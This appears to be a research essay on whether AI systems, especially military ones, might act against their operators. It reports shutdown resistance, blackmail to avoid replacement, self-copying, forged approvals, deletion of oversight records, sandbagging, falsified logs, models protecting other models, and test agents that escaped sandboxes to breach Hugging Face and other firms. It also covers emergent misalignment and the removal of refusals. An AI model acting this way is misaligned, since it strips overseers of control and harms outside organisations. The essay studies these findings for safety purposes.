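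The game is limited because the operator's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is best. If the robot could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, look for itself and then decide. The game also applies only to a robot that aims for what is good for the human, and a drone that aims for points does not. When its operator forbids a strike, the drone learns nothing that would lower the value it puts on the strike.

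If an operator approves everything, deferring to him is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the system has no reason to bypass him. Its perfect record of obedience would therefore be very weak evidence of what it would do if someone said no.

### Does almost any goal favour staying switched on?

The drone had a specific reason to resist, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that the problem is general, because a system can't achieve most goals if someone has switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into what he called instrumental convergence. Some things, such as staying in operation, are useful to systems with very different goals. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, says more simply that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

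Some people think this fear comes from treating machines like people. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research for years, has argued that machines won't try to preserve themselves unless someone builds that drive into them. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his view, evolution gave humans both, but engineers can build intelligence without the wish to dominate.

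They are probably right about domination. But the coffee robot doesn't want to dominate anyone, and it values its survival only because it has to survive to deliver coffee.

LeCun's point about building in the drive is also less comforting in war, because armed forces have good reasons to do so. They want a drone to dodge missiles, resist jamming and continue its mission when it loses contact. Each of these abilities could make the drone harder for its own operator to stop. A drone trained to treat a sudden order to return as a possible enemy trick might ignore a real order.

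Thorstad (2026) makes a better objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Even if survival helps with most goals, a system can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and we can't predict that it will resist shutdown without knowing how much weight it gives to each. He compares such a system to his dog, who wants to eat the disgusting things he finds on walks but drops them when told to.

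To make the argument more rigorous, Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a system that prefers what will happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. One assumption is that the system cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has interfered with the off button. Thorstad replies that a system that cares about human wishes would care whether it had interfered, and that a request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong.

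Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered another proof, about situations a system never met in training. They assume the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced perfect behaviour in training. It follows that, with most of those goals, the system would avoid being switched off in a suitably chosen new situation. Thorstad thinks this underestimates what systems learn from experience, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

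Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He argues that extinction would interfere with many goals a system might have. This argument is weaker against a smaller disaster. The loss of one headquarters would hardly interfere with most goals, so a system could resist shutdown there with little harm to its other goals.

Still, his point about multiple goals suggests that an attack on the operator requires both a narrow goal and the ability to plan around the operator, which don't usually occur together. A drone trained only to score points has a narrow goal but may not be able to plan that well. A large language model is better at planning, but it has also learned a great deal about what people want and been trained to follow instructions. The worst case would be a capable model that someone then trains hard on a military score, so that winning gradually outweighs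 everything else it has learned.

One proposed remedy is to train a system to have no preference about how long it stays on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button lengthens the game. The trained agents collected coins efficiently in the time they had, but chose at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad objects that the agents miss coins they could easily have collected. An army might accept that loss, but a drone with no preference about lasting longer might also make too little effort to avoid being shot down.

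### The shutdown tests of 2025

In May 2025, Palisade Research ran early tests of whether any of this happens in practice, using OpenAI's models. In a fuller version, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script.

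Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. Asking them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that most models became more likely to resist when the request was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank anything a user types. Developers might expect the request to work best there, and an army would probably put its rules about stop orders in the same place.

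Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, ran its own version of the test. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved over 1,000 runs of each variant. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down, so its figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

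| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has finished the task | 100% |

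OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three variants. The models resisted when shutdown would interrupt an unfinished task and nobody had made clear which instruction mattered more. If they had been resisting in order to survive, the threat to wipe and replace them should have produced the most resistance. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. That is a reasonable guess, since the maths was easy and the notice was dramatic.

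Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, but there is still dispute about how reassuring this is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and little evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda. Critics commenting on their post replied that a model that disables a script to finish its maths is reasoning in just the way Omohundro feared. A clear instruction blocks one such action, but nobody can write instructions against all of them.

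The DeepMind team's view seems sensible for an ordinary business, which can usually add the missing sentence. Military orders are more likely to conflict. A unit might tell an agent to keep an air-defence network running whatever happens, and later need to shut it down because it has started tracking friendly aircraft. If the first order was emphatic and nobody mentioned shutdown, the agent would be in much the same position as Gemini in the first row of the table, but the stakes would be much higher than in a maths test.

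### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's best-known test from 2025 is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. A model working as an assistant in a fictional company could learn from the company's email that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026).

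In one variant, the model had no assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and its replacement would have the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others expressed doubt that the replacement would share their aims. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

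Critics have good reason to call the test artificial. The emails contained almost nothing except a threat and a secret the model could use to stop it, so the model may have done what the story seemed to require. Real managers seldom leave such evidence where the software they are about to replace can read it. But an AI system that reads an intelligence service's email would see plenty of secrets, and some of its users might behave like the manager.

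Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail on this test. Anthropic thinks the behaviour came from the models' initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it because that training consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. In a post on X, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. The experiment in *Teaching Claude why* supports the general explanation about training better than the claim about evil AI, since it did not isolate stories about evil machines from everything else in the initial training.

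Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although the examples closely resembled the test. Adding explanations of the AI's values and ethics to the examples reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Because those examples were quite different from the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

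The models may also have learned to recognise the test. According to a company safety report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Researchers later suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. That rate would still be alarming in a headquarters, but it is much lower than 96%, so the training seems to have done more than teach the model to recognise a test.

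### What newer models do

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in newer models by putting them in more elaborate simulated jobs. In one, the operator had told an agent built on Google's Gemini to comply gracefully with any order to shut down. When the order came, the agent first copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make more copies. When told to remove the copy, it deleted the public request and secretly made another copy.

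In another simulation, closer to military work, Gemini was defending a computer network and read messages about a review that might restrict its independence. Its supervisor, who was about to board a plane, told it to make whatever changes would improve security. Gemini installed unauthorised security procedures and forged the supervisor's name as the approver. It then deleted files after learning that it could lose the right to edit the system for making unauthorised changes. It undermined the records the supervisor would need to restrain it, but didn't attack her.

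These are single transcripts that the team found by searching for bad behaviour, so we can't infer from them how common it is. The team counted results in a third scenario, where an AI company's agent objected to an experiment it had orders to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered, in one run of 20. Several others interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. An officer would at least know about open interference, but might still lose control of an operation.

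Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also suspected it was being tested in 12 of the 20 runs. Even so, a blackmail score of zero doesn't mean that models have stopped working against their operators.

Models can also protect each other. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. If the result holds in other settings, an army that uses one AI agent to monitor another should at least check that the monitor will report the other agent.

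A Google DeepMind team reached a more reassuring result on self-preservation. When the researchers removed language stressing the model's goal, the model almost stopped scheming and committing sabotage to preserve itself. Fortune reports that the team also noted that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts. Armed forces might use it more often, since they commonly give orders to complete a mission at any cost.

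A weakness of most of these tests is that a model may realise the situation is invented. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) describes a way to turn recordings of agents' ordinary work into shutdown tests. Tests made this way should be harder to recognise. An army could do the same with recordings from its own exercises, adding a stop order when the agent is closest to finishing.

Developers can also limit what resistance would achieve. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output does nothing until some other program carries it out. If that program blocks any command that would affect the off switch, or if a separate machine controls the switch that cuts the power, the model's preferences matter much less. This is fairly easy to arrange for an agent in a data centre, but much harder for a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio, because the jamming also stops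 the operator from using a remote switch.

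## Does teaching a model to do harm make it dangerous to its makers?

The main evidence that harmful behaviour can spread beyond what a model was trained to do is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of harm also behaves badly on unrelated tasks. This matters to armed forces because much of what they might train a model to do involves hurting or deceiving people. But most experiments so far have taught models to cheat or endanger the people they were supposed to help, which soldiers fighting within the rules don't do.

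### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole.

The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The team then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

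The 20% figure comes from only eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked these because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even 6% is a lot for a model that nobody trained to say such things. An officer who asked 50 questions a day like those in the test would get about three misaligned answers.

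Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of model for comparison, and none became misaligned in the same way. One learned from secure code, so the cause was not simply fine-tuning on programming tasks. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so the code alone was not enough to cause the problem.

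The third model learned to comply with harmful requests but didn't start giving malicious answers to innocent questions. The model trained on hidden security holes did start giving such answers, though it usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues think the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to show. Giving a beginner dangerous code without a warning betrays him in a way that a teacher supplying the same code on request does not.

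Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports have also given misaligned answers, up to 40% of the time. Training on lists of numbers had the same effect when the lists came from a model told to be evil and were full of numbers such as 666. With the number lists, the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

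### Competing explanations

One popular explanation is that the training selects a character. A language model learns from writing by and about all sorts of people, real and fictional, and can imitate many of them. Later training steers it towards one character, the helpful assistant. If fine-tuning then shows the assistant secretly planting security holes, the model shifts towards the kind of character who would do that, and in human writing such characters tend to be nasty in other ways too.

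Some evidence for this comes from inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. They could make the misalignment worse by strengthening this pattern and reduce it by weakening the pattern.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect is more predictable than talk of an evil character suggests. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice, then gave them 822 real chatbot users' requests that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They also measured how close each request was to the training examples, using the numbers the original model computes when it processes text.

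Answers tended to be more harmful when the request was closer to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew and 0 no relationship. In the original models, it was only −0.07. The team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20, so the pattern for single requests is probably messier.

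The team also tested whether engineers could find one internal direction responsible for misalignment and remove it from any model. The directions were similar in versions of the same model trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a similarity score of 0.77 out of a possible 1. The score between the medical and insecure-code versions was −0.04, which means their directions had almost nothing in common.

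The medical version gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut that to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3%. A fix can carry over between similar kinds of training data, but an engineer who assumes it always will could make a model worse.

Li and colleagues also argue against the evil-character explanation. When they simply told models to act evil, the harmfulness of the answers did not consistently fall with distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. The evil-character explanation could also be true despite the finding about distance, since a character might come out most strongly in situations like those in which the model learned it.

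Even if a model misbehaves mainly on requests similar to its harmful training, an army that uses it could still be at risk. If an intelligence service trained a model to deceive enemy officers, the most similar requests would be about messages and officers, and the service's own staff would make many of them.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) suggests that the training also damages a model's ability to play any character consistently. Costa and Vicente had models answer 30 moral questions while playing each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose either end of the rating scale in 73% of its answers, up from 19%. The models also became much less likely to give the same answer when asked again.

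However, much of this damage came from fine-tuning in general. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. A headquarters that tells its model to act as a cautious legal adviser should therefore check that the model can still do so after any fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

### Stopping the training early

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to too much training. They fine-tuned twelve openly available models on insecure code, training each one twice. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Larger models tended to be worse affected, which is a concern for anyone who wants to fine-tune the most capable ones.

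The models often learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill after eight of the 40 training steps, with no measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the team could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI doesn't let customers stop GPT-4o's training partway and inspect it, so the team made it learn more slowly. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

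Early stopping did not work with reckless medical advice. All twelve models trained on it became misaligned before learning 90% of the task. Some of this was the trained behaviour showing up again, since the test questions also concerned people's safety. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also tested several training schedules with risky financial advice and found none that gave a clearly better-behaved model for the same amount of learning.

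Early stopping therefore seems most useful when the harmful task is very different from what people will later ask the model to do. For example, it might help if a model learns to write sabotaged code and then answers questions about fuel supplies. It probably won't help much if a model learns to give enemy medics false advice and then advises friendly medics.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue that the usual misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, on which model judges the answers and on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested separately for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and excluded questions from the area each model had been trained on. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate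 could behave very differently. This would matter to an army because a model that deceives its commander is much more dangerous to its own side than one that is merely abusive, even if both have the same overall rate.

### Lawful force and hidden harm

Most military training data would look nothing like the insecure-code examples. Suppose an officer asks a model which of three bridges to destroy to delay an armoured column. In a good training example, the model would answer honestly and point out that one bridge leads to a hospital. The model helps to cause harm, but openly, for the person who asked, and within rules about whom the army may attack, so the example doesn't train it to betray its user.

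The comparison model whose users had asked for insecure code is some evidence that this difference matters. The match is imperfect because flawed code for a security class hurts nobody, while an attack on a bridge may kill people. A model could conceivably learn from thousands of examples of such attacks that hurting people is generally fine.

Some military training data is also much closer to the dangerous kind. A deception unit might train a model to win an enemy officer's trust and then mislead him. In the training data, the officer might look just like an ordinary user, and the examples would show an assistant betraying him. Records of real operations could include unlawful strikes that nobody labelled as unlawful. Mistakes in the data could also be a problem, since Wang and colleagues found that mixing correct and incorrect examples could produce broad misalignment, depending on the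 share that were incorrect.

A small test in 2026, prompted by the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, came closer to the uses that worry people. The people who ran it argued that using advanced models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons would create a significant risk of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on three sets of 3,000 questions and answers. Two sets contained answers that eroded privacy, one weakly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash action without human approval.

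| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 74.1 |
| Weak erosion of privacy | 0.25% | 79.0 |
| Strong erosion of privacy | 11.25% | 55.0 |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% | 74.3 |

The result for autonomy counts against half of their argument. They had claimed there was a risk, and their own test found no sign of it. The test used no weapons data, so it doesn't show that training a model to control weapons is safe. But their warning is hard to reconcile with their own prediction about such data. They thought weapons examples would be unlikely to add much misalignment because models have already read so many stories about AI misusing weapons.

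The privacy test mostly confirms that the effects of training on bad advice can spread, and it provides little evidence about surveillance. The training answers were wrong or recommended bad habits, such as not using two-factor authentication, the extra login check that protects an account if somebody steals the password. The model was learning to give users bad advice about their own security, which is much more like giving bad medical advice than like searching phone records for a police officer.

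The model's small size doesn't fully explain the null result. Tice and colleagues found that all four of their main models, which were equally small, became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. But a model that small might learn less from subtle examples than the models an army would use. The test also covered only one fine-tuned model for each set.

### Models trained to help with anything

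An army that wants a model to answer questions about explosives or ambushes might train it never to refuse. Developers already make such models, called helpful-only models, partly to find out how a system could help a criminal if its safeguards failed. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study that Anthropic's fellowship programme supported, looked for side effects of this training in five of them.

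Three of the five models showed some misalignment. The worst was Jinx, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by wishing for fewer restrictions so it could help users better. Even that could be a problem, because an operator may need to impose restrictions quickly.

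Most of the models also agreed with users who were plainly delusional. In a military headquarters this could be a more serious problem than the occasional villainous speech, because a commander who wrongly believes the enemy is about to surrender needs a model that will contradict him.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests after the researchers explicitly told them to refuse. This is a problem for an army that plans to remove a model's refusals and then add its own rules in the standing instructions. The model might answer the questions about ambushes, as the army wanted, but also help a soldier who asked how to hide the killing of a prisoner.

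The researchers then trained their own models to comply with harmful requests and saw many of the same problems. Misalignment generally grew as training went on. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no extreme misalignment. Their finding that compliance training causes misalignment seems to conflict with Betley and colleagues' comparison model, which learned to comply without becoming broadly misaligned. Differences in the data may explain this, since the researchers found that compliance examples from different sources caused different amounts of misalignment.

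Teaching the models a coherent character reduced misalignment. The researchers wrote a description of a model that helps with everything but is otherwise well behaved, and trained the models on questions about it. They also trained some models on invented documents describing such a character. The models became better at refusing when told to, but still often agreed with delusional users.

Models trained on the invented documents also did badly on arithmetic tests on purpose more often when a good score would have led to retraining that interfered with their goal. Sometimes they did this even when nobody had given them a goal. An army testing such a model could therefore underestimate what it can do.

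### Military models that already exist

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the American company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned for military tasks. The company started with gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had released for anyone to use, and trained it on 1.6 million questions and answers that other models had written from military documents and websites. The fine-tuned model runs on a laptop without an internet connection and did at least as well as GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests.

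This training used mostly correct information, which other experiments suggest is fairly safe. Evidence about the starting model is also encouraging. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, gpt-oss-20b showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and did slightly better than the version trained on secure code.

But EdgeRunner 20B refused nearly all the questions its makers most wanted it to answer. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. EdgeRunner 20B answered only 3% of them. The team then used abliteration, which compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and removes the difference, and the model answered about 70%.

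This lowered its score by about 2% on military tasks, but by 13% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model may just have become worse at reasoning about such questions, so the lower score doesn't mean it had become deceptive. When the team raised the answer rate to 93%, the military score fell by 14%. They concluded that a military model should never learn these refusals, but should keep other safety behaviour that doesn't interfere with a mission.

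No one appears to have published a test of whether a military model has developed emergent misalignment, though a supplier or an armed force may have run one privately. The original EdgeRunner 20B showed no significant drop on TruthfulQA, but this is only slightly reassuring. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, five of the 15 affected runs showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so checking for one can easily miss the other.

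The company could test this properly and fairly cheaply by putting the same few hundred unrelated questions to gpt-oss-20b, EdgeRunner 20B and the version without refusals, then comparing the answers. If only the last one misbehaved, the cause would be removing the refusals rather than teaching the model about war.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model becomes misaligned because its training examples seem to show a treacherous assistant, developers can try to change that impression. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, for example by telling the model that it is malicious. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model learns to behave badly when told to, and is less likely to learn bad behaviour as part of its normal character.

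Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which this reduced misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini. But the right prompts could still bring much of the misaligned behaviour back. Domingues and colleagues similarly warn that some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts.

A more direct remedy is to train the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues found that 200 of them completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. That is very little training, but they would need to test the model in many contexts to tell whether the misalignment was gone or only harder to trigger.

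Inoculation prompting might suit a deception unit quite well, since the unit wants the model to lie only when dealing with the enemy, and the instruction would mark those conversations. But an intruder who learned the wording could add it to a conversation with the unit's own staff, and the model might start lying to them. An ordinary order that resembled the instruction could have the same effect, so the unit would need to test the model with real orders as well as invented questions.

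## Have AI agents already acted against the people who run them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and took control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody had told them to do either. Earlier experiments used invented offices and war games, but these computers were real. The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than to hurt OpenAI, but they went past limits they understood.

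Cyber conflict is the nearest thing to a real test of whether an AI protector would endanger its own side. An agent that is good at attacking computers runs on a computer itself, usually with some connection to others, whereas a simulated drone can't leave its simulator. Armed forces, including the US Army's Cyber Command, already use such agents.

Attack and defence need much the same skill, because a model that finds a hole in a program can help the program's owner repair it or help an intruder use it. Developers therefore measure how well a new model can attack before they release it, partly so that defenders can find weaknesses first. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI says it runs these tests without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, since the filters would hide what the model can do. It relies instead on a *sandbox*, a closed environment that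 should have no open route to the internet. The method makes sense, but it puts the fewest restraints on the models most capable of attack, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this affects 30–40% of the target programs.

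OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one works for Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board on a shared internal server to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

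Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

The attack faded partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them, but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

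On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating a different alarm found some of the credentials that the attacker had taken from Hugging Face, which is how OpenAI first learned that its own agents were probably responsible.

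OpenAI could have noticed the problem much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and did not act on others.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there was some forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued into July |
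| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board and probing the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal server and taken administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the server and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents were doing unusual things inside OpenAI's network, and had Hugging Face's credentials | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and began removing the agents' access |

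The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but it is easy to understand, because a team that runs hacking tests all day expects its alarms to go off. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise how much the agents were communicating, although others in the company had seen it.

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work on the family of research models involved. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and any models derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September it said it would pause most training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause followed an agent getting around limits on its internet access during a training run, while the Associated Press linked it to agents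 that had probed US government websites over the summer.

### What the agents were after

Early on, agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

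OpenAI's report gives a slightly different motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues' account fits the messages better, since many of the agents were already sure their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Those that joined thought the attack would help the group learn to cheat, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

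Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. That doesn't fit well with the Skynet picture of a machine fighting for its own survival, but it offers operators little comfort. Unlike human plotters, the agents found one another almost at once, and within three hours of the first message, 53 of them had posted nearly 1,200. They also understood messages that would have baffled most people, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

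A few agents gave many of the orders, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so an agent may have treated a message from another agent as a legitimate instruction. A cyber unit that runs hundreds of agents would need to control whose instructions they accept, or one agent with a bad plan could redirect the rest.

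The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands or results that an agent had faked. All of these fakes were small trials. When the agents explained why, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. However, one agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code gave it a harmless-sounding description, which could have misled the company's staff.

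Wijk and colleagues could also have missed worse deception. They had six days at OpenAI and well over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they admit they can't rule out that it lied to them. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

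The agents harmed OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. Besides the outage in early July, agents tampered with trusted software in OpenAI's research network to try to make a machine they had to break into run their version. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over a group of OpenAI's machines and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. That model used material that agents had left behind in the earlier attack. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems but found no effect on customers' data or products.

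None of this shows that the agents were trying to harm OpenAI itself. They treated its systems as tools or obstacles. But that is enough for an agent pursuing a goal to act against its developer, and the July attack is the clearest real case so far.

### Other incidents and tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and then got into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest case dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

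Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left internet access on, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment. A model that has been ordered to attack a network and can reach a real company's server may mistake the server for part of the exercise. The models harmed outside companies, and Anthropic reported no attempt by a model to harm Anthropic itself.

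Anthropic found the three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That rate may understate how often Claude attacks real companies when it can reach them, because most of the runs may have had no internet access. A better estimate would count only the runs in which Claude could have reached a real company.

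Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), temporarily halted some training. According to a report on Webull, it later raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of the summer's disclosures.

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, as The Decoder reports, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests in July. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The problem therefore isn't limited to OpenAI's server or Anthropic's contractor.

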